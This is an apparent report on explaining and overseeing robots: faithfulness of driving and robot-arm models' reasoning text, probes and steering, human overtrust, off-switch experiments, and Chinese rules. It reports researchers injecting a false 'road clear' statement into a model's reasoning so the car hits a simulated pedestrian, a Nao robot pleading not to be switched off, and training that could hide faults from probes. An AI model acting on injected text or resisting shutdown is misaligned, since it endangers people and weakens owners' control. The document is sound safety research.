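In one test, the robot failed to bring a coffee because it was charging, which disables navigation. Both HEXAR and the merged version gave this reason, but the merged version incorrectly added that the plan had been wrong. An owner who believed that explanation might have tried to fix a plan that worked.

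The selector chose the wrong explainer only once, in a case much like the cup example. The plan had left out a trip to the living room, and someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which didn't have enough information to answer.

These results are good, with two reservations. The three people who graded the answers were members of the research team, though they didn't know which method had produced each answer. The navigation explainer had a list of possible failures, so it may do worse on a failure missing from that list.

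HEXAR could probably identify a closed door or a missing step as the reason for the abandoned tea. It would have trouble finding the cause if a single neural network controlled the arm and had mistaken one table for another. The arm's log might show only that the network ran and finished, and every module would report success.

### Text that a robot writes before it moves

A reasoning trace is the text that some robot models write before they act. Some of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models produce one, and so does Nvidia's Alpamayo family of driving models. In August 2026 Nvidia opened a new version, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use. It outputs a chain of reasoning and a driving intention along with the car's path, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report. In December NVIDIA (2026) described using Alpamayo to guide robots as well.

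The cup robot might write, "The cup is in the gripper. The coffee table is ahead. Put the cup on the table." An owner with no technical knowledge could see the mistake immediately. But the text is a faithful explanation only if it reflects how the network chose the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it is faithful.

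Alpamayo's design shows how a network's text can fail to match the car's movement. One part of the network writes a sentence based on the camera images. Another part then draws the car's path, using both the sentence and the images. If the images alone are enough, the second part can draw the path without using the sentence.

### How to test whether the text matters

Text and movement can agree without one causing the other, because both may be responses to the same picture. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in robots, uses a ladder of causal knowledge from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. The lowest rung is seeing that two things go together. The next is changing one and watching the other, and the highest is working out what would have happened if things had been different.

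A researcher who has the cup robot's network and a recording of its camera images could test the text like this:

1. Put the robot's own text back in unchanged. The movement should stay the same, or the method of inserting text is itself disturbing the result.
2. Reword the text without changing its meaning, to see how much wording alone affects the movement.
3. Change the meaning, for example to "This is the hall table. Keep carrying the cup."
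4. Replace the text with nonsense, or delete it.

If the meaning matters, the third change should make the robot keep hold of the cup, and rewording or nonsense should not.

### What happened when researchers changed the text

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested a driving model called ORION whose text looked trustworthy. In simulated scenes, the car sped up, slowed down or held its speed as the text indicated 74–100% of the time. They then inserted text that ORION had produced while braking throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 82% of steps, and by an average of 0.44 metres across all steps. The text's meaning had little to do with this effect, since the same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" over and over had nearly twice the effect.

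Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a warning about a car that wasn't there, Alpamayo travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. They caution that the simulator doesn't look like the real roads Alpamayo trained on, which probably made the model rely on the text more than usual.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of real drives. Changing the decision in the model's text moved the end of its planned path about 2.1 metres further than rewording the text without changing the decision did. That was roughly a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and two metres can determine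 whether a car stops short of a pedestrian crossing.

They also checked whether the models went in the direction their text indicated. When Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned moving left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure is crude for small movements, because a car that edges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the meaning of its text affected its path less than deleting the text did.

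| Model | Does the movement match the text? | Does changing the meaning change the movement? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION (car) | Usually | Hardly |
| AutoVLA (car) | Usually, for left and right | A little |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (car) | Poorly, for left and right | Yes |
| DeepThinkVLA (robot arm) | Rarely, for gripping and letting go | Sometimes, for the names of objects |

A person who only checked whether each model's text matched its movement would trust ORION and AutoVLA most, although the meaning of their text affects their movement least.

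A driving model that follows its reasoning text will also follow mistakes in it, and anyone who can write to that text can steer the car. Nguyen and colleagues put a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a false statement that the road was clear into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. It still stopped every time for another car blocking the lane, which was harder to miss.

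### The robot arm that closed when its text announced a release

DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm and writes new text before every ten small movements, so it is closer to the robot with the cup. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in simulation what its gripper did after the text announced a grasp or a release. The gripper moved as announced 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Barely moving was probably harmless in some cases, since a gripper already holding an object doesn't need to close again. But after text announcing a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. An owner who read "release the cup" would learn very little about whether the robot was about to let go.

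Karnik and colleagues then corrected the text as the model wrote it. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%. In a separate test, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own text and 90 times with gibberish, out of 100 attempts with each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

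Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same model and found that its text could strongly affect its success rate. When they changed the object named in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. They then kept the faulty instruction but supplied the text the model would have written for the correct one, and the rate rose to 59%. When they left the instruction correct and changed the objects only in the text, the rate fell to 77%.

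The two results probably differ because of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so only words can tell the robot which one to do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the task, changing the objects in the text lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points. When the picture and the instruction already make the task clear, the robot can do it without its text. If the cup robot works the same way, correcting "coffee table" to "hall table" might change where it puts the cup, but adding "don't let go yet" might have no effect.

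Researchers have also tried to make the text more faithful. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a system that checks possible movements against the written plan while the robot is running and picks one that fits. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a driving model with a reward for consistency between the scene, the text and the path. Compared with training for accurate paths alone, this raised the share of traces in which every step was consistent from 43% to 61%, but it also increased the average path error from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent text doesn't prove that the network used it.

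These researchers made their changes in simulation or on recorded drives, not on a physical robot in a home.

### Probes and features

A researcher can examine the network's internal activity instead of relying on text. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Nobody decides in advance what each number will mean. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and an idea such as "fast" often corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the activations represent the idea.

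A probe is a small formula that reads one fact from the activations. To build one for "the robot is holding a cup", a researcher records activations at thousands of moments and labels each moment "holding" or "not holding". A computer then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe's estimate of the probability that the robot is holding a cup is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*·*h* + *b*))

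Here *h* is the list of activations, *a* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The term *a*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. With only three activations, 2, 0 and 1, weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and a *b* of −1, *a*·*h* + *b* would be 2.5, and the probe's estimated probability would be about 92%.

A probe for "coffee table ahead" could help explain the abandoned tea. A high reading in the hall would suggest that the network had mistaken the side table for a coffee table. A low reading would suggest that it had recognised the table correctly and that something went wrong later. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a fault of the second kind. More than 99% of the time, its probes could read how the network had connected words to the scene, so the problem lay in how the network turned that information into movement. The paper also shows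 why a probe can't prove a cause, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations by adding together a few features from a long list. Researchers then look at the situations in which each feature is active and try to name it. One feature might be active whenever a cup is tilted. The method needs a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics.

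### Turning up "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a method that needs no extra data. In part of each layer, every neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the output, in proportion to how active the neuron is:

output = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *f*₁ is the activation of the first neuron and *w*₁ is its fixed list. Many robot models start out as models of images and language, so researchers can translate each list into the words it makes more likely. In one such language model, one neuron made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Häon and colleagues grouped neurons whose words related to an idea such as "slow", and set all their activations to a chosen value, *α*. This changes each neuron's contribution to the output by (*α* − *f*)*w*. The method, called steering, works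 without retraining the network.

They first steered OpenVLA, a robot model, in ten simulated household tasks. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up. The standardised effect size (0 means no difference and 0.8 is usually considered large) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, depending on the number of neurons and the value of *α*. Turning up the "up" neurons worked much better in the later layers than in the early ones.

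Häon and colleagues also used a physical UR5 robot arm running a model called π0-FAST. They trained the model on 75 examples of moving a toy penguin to a basket at various heights and 120 of moving a toy seal to a plate at various speeds, without labelling the heights or speeds. Turning up "low" produced the lowest paths in ten attempts, and turning up "slow" produced the slowest movements. "High" and "fast" made little difference. Steering worked better than adding the word "low" or "slow" to the instruction.

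The speed result is weaker than it sounds because, in that test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered network would have done. Only the height test shows steering change how a physical robot moved, and it used one arm and one toy.

Later work has tried to make steering more reliable. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a fixed amount of steering raised the robot's hand but made the robot fail many of its tasks. Its method therefore adjusts the amount continuously according to what the robot is doing. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies steering to models that predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move.

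### A warning light that is also a dial

People could use the same direction in a network both to inspect a robot and to override it. If the reading for "slow" was low while the robot carried a full cup of tea, a light could warn the owner. The owner, or a separate safety program, could then turn "slow" up. The robot would keep carrying the tea but more gently, which is often better than stopping abruptly.

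Karnik and colleagues built something similar for reasoning text. A second network used the camera images and the unfinished text to predict whether the finished text would be correct. When it predicted a mistake, it steered the choice of the next words. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this cut Alpamayo 1.5's collisions from 46 to 32. The researchers had chosen those drives because the unsteered model went far off course, which could make almost any change look good. But picking the best of four reasoning traces didn't reduce collisions on the same drives, so the steering probably helped. Across all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was small enough to be due to chance.

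A direction that can warn of a problem may not work for controlling the robot, because the network may not use the information that a probe reads. Control can also have side effects. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", so using that group to slow a robot holding hot tea could make it get stuck, which is no safer.

Makers could also make the warning light unreliable by training the network until the light stops coming on. The network might still have the fault but no longer show it where the probe measures. Steering can't replace an emergency stop because it leaves the network controlling the movement.

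### Speed, coverage, skill and software updates

Reasoning text takes time to write. With Karnik and colleagues' correction system, Alpamayo 1.5 needed about 2.3 seconds per decision on a powerful data-centre chip, roughly 80% longer than without the system. A car at 30 mph travels about 30 metres in that time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discusses how to run such models on a car's own computer. Letting the robot move while it is still writing saves time, but *Fast ECoT* (2025) found that this generally made the text less faithful, probably because the text lagged behind the movement. Probes are much faster because each reading takes only a short calculation.

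Researchers have interpreted only a small part of any robot's network. Häon and colleagues examined ten neurons from each layer and counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of the thirty words most strongly associated with it had something in common. Some neurons had no pattern that anyone could name. So even if an inspector can't find a direction for "child", the network may still take children into account.

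Steering also takes skill, because someone has to choose the layer, the neurons and the strength, and a poor choice can have no effect or ruin the task. An owner would need a dial that the maker had already tested on that robot with full cups.

Even a well-tested dial may stop working as intended after a software update. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a neuron's list can shift between models, between tasks and over time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* notes that features learned separately for each model are hard to compare, because each model ends up with its own set. A maker that retrains its robots every month would have to recheck every probe and dial each time, or the control marked "slow" might do something else.

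### Whether it is enough to test behaviour

Some engineers would test what the robot does instead of reading its network. A robot hurts people through its movements, whatever its activations were, and testing movements doesn't require a theory of what a neuron means. Good performance doesn't require readable reasoning either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving network that outperformed Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation at less than a hundredth of its size.

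Testing can also provide strong evidence about common situations. If a robot delivers 30,000 cups without a failure, its failure rate is very likely below one in 10,000. That would take one robot more than four years at 20 cups a day, but a thousand robots could do it in two days.

But nearly all of those deliveries would be ordinary. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add rare dangers, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 real street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 planned a suitable path in about 15% of them. Its path and text were both suitable responses, for matching reasons, in less than 5%, or about three scenes. The model trained for consistency achieved this in five scenes, too small a difference to show that faithful reasoning helps. None of the models had trained on generated images, so they might do better with real fires.

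This test of behaviour exposed the weakness without anyone looking inside the network, which supports the case for testing. Inspection adds a check on whether the car did the right thing for the right reason. In most of the scenes where Alpamayo 1.5 planned a suitable path, its text gave no matching reason. The model may have recognised the danger without mentioning it, or changed course for another reason and happened to plan a suitable path. A tester who notices the missing reason can try more scenes of the same kind.

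Tests of behaviour should therefore decide whether a robot may carry hot tea near people. The evidence for inspecting the network is not yet strong enough to make up for a poor test result. Inspection can still help engineers choose what to test next and work out why a test failed.

### What an owner, a repairer and an investigator can use today

An owner can use very little of this directly. If the robot displays its reasoning, text that names the wrong table is a good reason to stop it, because stopping does little harm and the robot might do what the text describes. Correct text is much weaker evidence that the robot will do the right thing. The owner can also test the robot by moving the side table out of the hall and asking for another cup, preferably an empty one. If the robot then goes all the way to the sofa, the table probably contributed to the earlier mistake.

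A repairer can do more if the robot has separate modules with good logs. HEXAR ran on a consumer graphics card, so explanations like these don't need a data centre. If a single network controls the arm, the repairer needs a copy of that network and the camera footage. The repairer can then change the text, or erase the table from the images, and check how the network's output changes. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that had appeared in driving models' text. The new text left out the erased objects, but the planned paths didn't always change to match. Few makers of home robots are likely to give an independent repairer that much access.

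Someone investigating an injury needs the exact version of the network that was running, along with the images, the instruction and any reasoning text from that moment. An update installed the next day could make the accident impossible to reproduce. UN rules require automated cars to carry a recorder, but those rules don't cover home robots.

Even full access to a network has limits. KE:SAI notes that Nvidia has published Alpamayo 1's network but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training method. An investigator could test how the model responds to a picture of a falling cyclist, but couldn't tell whether it had ever trained on one. Probes and features can help the investigator find a possible cause of an accident, but the investigator should confirm it by replaying the accident with that cause removed.

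## Experiments on trusting, obeying and switching off robots

A stop button protects people only if somebody presses it, and an owner at home could fail to press one that works. In some experiments people followed a robot they had good reason to doubt, and in others they left a robot running because it asked them to.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", driven by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room on the way and circled twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's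 *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong. With a group that small, the share of similar people who would follow it could be as low as about 80%, but the researchers had expected most of the 13 to ignore it.

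They then tested robots that performed worse on another 16 people. Some saw the robot stop working and heard an experimenter say that it had broken down. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 still followed the robot. For six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still didn't go back the way they had come.

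The volunteers may have followed the robot for more innocent reasons than blind trust. They rated the emergency as unrealistic and few noticed the exit sign, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. They may also have been polite, or have thought that following the robot was part of the experiment, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports. Following it was also fairly reasonable, because a building's own emergency robot might know where the fire is and the back exit was real, though this defence doesn't apply to the dark room.

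Wagner also describes a later experiment by Booth and others on students who didn't know they were taking part. A robot tried to get through a secure door soon after the students had received a security warning. When it had an excuse, 80% let it in. Fifteen students said afterwards they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had opened the door anyway.

People are more sceptical of robots in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of a maze on a computer screen, and trust fell by 53% when the robot guided them badly. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a virtual evacuation in which some people also saw a crowd running the other way. The table compares this virtual evacuation with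 the staged fire.

| Setting | Followed a robot that had done well | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire, with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Simulation, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Simulation, crowd fleeing the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

The difference could be due to the smoke, the time pressure, the presence of a real robot or the feeling of being watched by an experimenter. The effect of the crowd is encouraging for households, where one person's doubts may make the others more willing to ignore the robot. But in another simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*).

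Obeying a robot can save lives. Wagner wants evacuation robots to act as authority figures because people are slow to leave. Six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks. A home robot that detects smoke at night should also be insistent.

In ordinary use, though, overtrust defeats the purpose of asking the owner. If the owner assumes the kitchen robot knows best and approves everything, the robot will pour away the pan of cloudy liquid whether or not it asks first. A robot that asks for approval should therefore say what it is unsure about ("This might be stock"), so that the owner has something to check.

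### Leaving a robot on because it objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested 85 people, nearly all students, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …*. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them and stuck to the task with the rest. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao protested in half the sessions, saying "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared of the dark.

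Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the protest left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Nao's earlier friendliness made no significant difference. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

The participants who left the robot on weren't refusing an order, and leaving it on did no harm. Three of them pointed out that they had been free to choose. People can be much harsher when somebody insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which every participant gave a robot what they were told was the maximum electric shock. A robot's plea is unlikely to stop a parent who sees it about to hurt a child. The risk that a plea will work is greater when the reason for switching the robot off is mild, such as wanting some privacy in the evening.

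The people who switched Nao off waited an average of 10 seconds before trying if it had protested, and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. The average wait was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike before it pleaded, but times in that group varied so widely that a few very hesitant people may account for much of the average.

The experiment also showed that the button was hard to use. A short press made Nao report its status, and only holding the button down switched it off. The experimenter had explained this beforehand, but only 36 of the 71 people who tried managed it in one attempt. Eight needed between four and seven attempts, and eleven participants needed help. This is a strong argument for a separate emergency stop that works with a single press.

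A plea also makes the owner's decision less informative to the robot. In the off-switch game, being left on suggests that the owner approves of what the robot is doing. If the owner leaves it on out of pity, the robot learns only that pleading works. A robot should still be able to give a factual warning, such as "I'm holding hot oil", while putting the pan down, but it has no good reason to say that it is frightened. Owners could also be able to turn off emotional pleas, and China has proposed a control for a home robot's emotional mode.

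A robot can make people uncomfortable when it stops, even if it says nothing. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch them, and then to switch the arm off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and most of this group described the arm as dying. For the rest, the arm slowly folded up before the power went off, and most said it had gone to sleep. The arm had nodded to the students when they sat down, which probably encouraged them to see it as a creature.

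The folding arm made a category 1 stop, as a kneeling robot does, so a safe shutdown may look much the same as one that people find easy to watch. But a gentle shutdown might make the owner slower to press the button next time. Students who saw the arm fold up also rated it as more likeable, intelligent and alive, and in earlier work by Bartneck and others, people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had seemed agreeable and intelligent. Oberlender and Erel didn't test whether a gentle shutdown causes such a delay.

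### Mistakes by an expressive robot

A charming robot can also lose people's trust. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 50 men talked with the humanoid robot Pepper while a hidden operator ran it from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with one group, while with the other it said the same things but kept still. In one task, each man chose the most useful object to have on a desert island. Pepper then argued for a different one, and the researchers recorded whether the man changed his mind.

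Pepper behaved well for two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Its influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and both groups said they trusted it less. The mistakes produced a distinctive pattern in the front of the brain, in areas people use to work out what others intend, only in the group with the expressive Pepper. In that group, men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the robot less. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a sign of vigilance. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, four of the same researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people took a motionless robot's error for a malfunction, but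 judged an animated robot as they would a person who had behaved badly.

The fall in influence is more convincing than the hormonal explanation. The link from brain activity through the hormone to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, and all the participants were young men who met one model of robot. The mistakes also came at the end of a session of about two and a half hours, when people may have been tired of Pepper's advice. A check that varied the order gave only weak support for the pattern.

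These men became wary after a few mistakes, while the volunteers in the smoke did not. One likely reason is that Pepper's mistakes were in the advice the men were judging, and they had time to think. The guide robot had made its mistake earlier, on a different errand. An owner might likewise grow suspicious of a robot that talks nonsense but still follow it when in a hurry.

Wariness makes an owner more willing to intervene, which is useful if the robot is unreliable. But a robot's manners, such as whether it interrupts people, can be a poor guide to how safely it carries pans. Owners need to judge each ability separately, and an expressive body seems to encourage them to judge the robot's character instead.

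### Whether the body makes the difference

Comparisons with robots on screens give only mixed support to the idea that the robot's body explains all these reactions. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with one on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt its presence or how engaged they were. Each result rests on 10 to 12 studies that often disagreed, so a body may still matter for some tasks.

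A robot's physical presence may also affect what people do more than what they report. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier review in which physical robots had a larger effect on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. Whether somebody presses a button is an objective measure. *Multiple-agent promotion in a grocery store* summarizes older studies that also found physical robots more persuasive and more trustworthy than virtual agents. However, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that a physical robot and a virtual one had equal influence on people identifying threats and deciding whether to kill them. Both versions were very humanlike, which may have hidden any effect of physical presence.

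Most of this research compares a robot with a picture of one, but a software assistant usually has no face or arms. *Botson* (2026) comes closer to the comparison an owner would make. People used the same language model through a robot and through a voice alone. They rated the voice 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, but on average trusted the two equally to give correct answers. The voice-only version sounded more natural, so the result may have little to do with bodies. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that people trusted text more than voices or bodies in healthcare, but it based this on two studies from one research group. A third study found that a body increased trust in more casual settings.

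Findings on obedience conflict as well. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people obeyed a robot security guard more readily if it seemed humanlike, and several others in which a humanlike appearance made no difference. One team found that people complied more with a robot that had authority, and another found the opposite.

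There is less evidence about blame. The experiment with Pepper suggests that gestures can make an error feel like bad behaviour, but it compared two styles of the same robot and did not test a version on a screen. If people react to a home robot this way, they may blame it when its manufacturer or a remote worker is at fault.

Social behaviour such as pleading, nodding and arguing therefore seems to matter at least as much as physical presence. A chatbot that begged its user not to close the window might well get some of the sympathy that the Nao robot did.

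### What people expect of a body in their home

Some expectations depend on having a body. The clearest is personal space, which a software assistant can't invade. People don't like a stranger standing too close, and a walking robot could also fall on them. One as tall as NEO could hit anyone within about 1.7 metres, which is further than friends usually stand apart when they talk.

Owners also want to know what a robot is about to do. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, distinguish predictable movement, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible movement, which reveals the goal. Suppose a cup and a hot kettle stand side by side. A robot reaching straight ahead is predictable to someone who knows it is fetching the cup, but anyone else has to wait until its hand has almost arrived. If the hand swings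 out early towards the side of the item it will take, everyone can see which one that is and has longer to object if it is the kettle. Software has to be predictable too, but it can list its next steps and wait for approval.

Designers also have to watch for signals they didn't intend. Oberlender and Erel mention an experiment in which an automatic door opened as people approached, and they took this as a welcome. A robot that turns its head away from someone undressing may seem to be giving them privacy while its wide-angle cameras still record everything.

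A robot can go into different rooms and record guests, or anything else that nobody meant to put into a computer. Software raises privacy problems too, and an assistant with access to years of messages may hold more secrets than a robot does, but its user mostly chose to write those messages.

Guests expect a robot to be polite. In a 2024 study by Erel and others, summarised by Oberlender and Erel, people enjoyed an interaction with a robot less, and were less willing to help it, if it hadn't greeted them. A greeting is also a good moment to tell a visitor how to stop the robot. A software assistant that writes to strangers for its owner should be polite too, though they can ignore a message more easily than a guest can ignore a robot.

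Software assistants and robots both have to distinguish the people they should obey from those they shouldn't. A software assistant may process a stranger's instructions in an email, but it can usually check who is logged in. A robot picks up speech from everyone in the room and has to stop for any of them, even before it has identified them. People also need to know when to obey a robot, as the students at the secure door showed. A child at home should learn not to open the front door just because a robot asks.

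### What daily use may change

These reactions may fade once the robot is no longer new. None of the participants in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment had switched off a Nao before, and they had known this one for ten minutes. An owner who turns a robot off every night will probably soon pay little attention to its protests. Horstmann and colleagues proposed comparing people who switch a robot off after every use with people who don't, preferably outside the laboratory.

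Limited evidence from long-term owners suggests the opposite. Oberlender and Erel describe interviews by Kamino and others with robot owners and repair companies. Owners often called repairs "treatment" or "hospitalization", and some companies offered funerals for robots they couldn't repair. People who have grown bored with their robots are less likely to send them for repair, so these owners were probably more attached than most. Still, their attachment had clearly outlasted the first few weeks.

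Overtrust could get worse with use. After months without an accident, an owner may trust the robot with a job it has never done, even though its record is good evidence only about familiar jobs. Drivers who used Tesla's driver assistance for a month learned to satisfy its attention warnings without necessarily paying more attention to the road.

Today's robots are also far more capable than the ones in most of these experiments, where a hidden person often drove the robot or chose its words. That could make trust in today's robots more justified. But a robot can now use a language model to hold the conversation without human help, and after a year in a home it could plead against being switched off much more persuasively than Nao did, for instance by mentioning a sick parent it helps to look after.

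A family could practise using the stop button once a month while the robot's hands are empty, with every adult and older child taking a turn. Drivers who have practised taking over from a self-driving car respond sooner the next time, and the same may be true of people stopping a robot. The drill would also show whether the robot still gets down safely and whether a visitor could work the button on the first try.

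## Rules being written for home robots in China and the European Union

China plans mandatory standards specifically for humanoid robots, while the European Union relies on broader laws about machinery, AI and defective products.

### China's planned ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, one of them on ethics. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on this plan from 3 to 9 December, though many news reports call it a draft standard. None of the standards is in force. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, gives each standard an 18-month development cycle, which would put the finished texts around mid-2028.

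The ethics standard is meant for humanoids that work closely with people, for example in home care or childcare. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists its main requirements:

- The robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- A one-touch control must turn off its emotional mode, and the robot must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it.
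- The user must actively confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand.
- The use of personal data needs informed consent, with automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion within set times. Whoever scraps a robot must destroy its data irreversibly.
- Each robot must have a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

The emotional control would have helped the people who left a Nao robot running because it begged them to. It may be hard to build if a single language model produces everything the robot says, because there is then no separate emotional part to disconnect. The maker would have to instruct the model to speak neutrally, and testers could check only how it then behaves. The plan also has to specify who may use the control. A daughter might want to turn off the emotional mode of a robot that her widowed father enjoys talking to. Modern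 Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) notes that MIIT accepts that companionship can benefit older people.

Constant reminders make the most sense for lifelike robots. In June the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1 series, whose software recognises more than 20 emotions. Customers had ordered over 13,000 by early July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). UBTech markets them as emotional companions but insists that they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". However, a reminder can mislead when a remote worker is controlling the robot, because a guest who hears "I am a robot" may conclude that nobody is watching.

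Modern Robotics found no detailed definition of intimate contact in the reports it checked. A robot that helps someone wash touches them intimately every day, and having to confirm each step would be tiresome. A person with dementia may be unable to confirm anything, and an unconscious person can't, so the final text needs rules for carers and emergencies.

A simpler form of the identifier already exists. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) describes a standard from June that gives every humanoid a 29-character code for life. By then more than 28,000 robots had one. Like a car's number plate, the code shows which machine was involved in an accident and who made it, but not who was controlling it. The standard also requires a repairer who replaces a key part to get authorisation, link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. This makes dangerous repairs harder to hide,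 but could leave owners dependent on repairers the maker approves.

### Stopping and recording in the Chinese plans

Turning off the emotional mode doesn't stop the robot's body. A robot carrying hot oil across the kitchen would keep moving. Reports such as The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) concentrate on the emotional rules, but the eight companion standards may matter more for safety. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that they cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. A requirement for an emergency stop would fit in the mechanical safety standard, but MIIT has not yet proposed the text of that standard.

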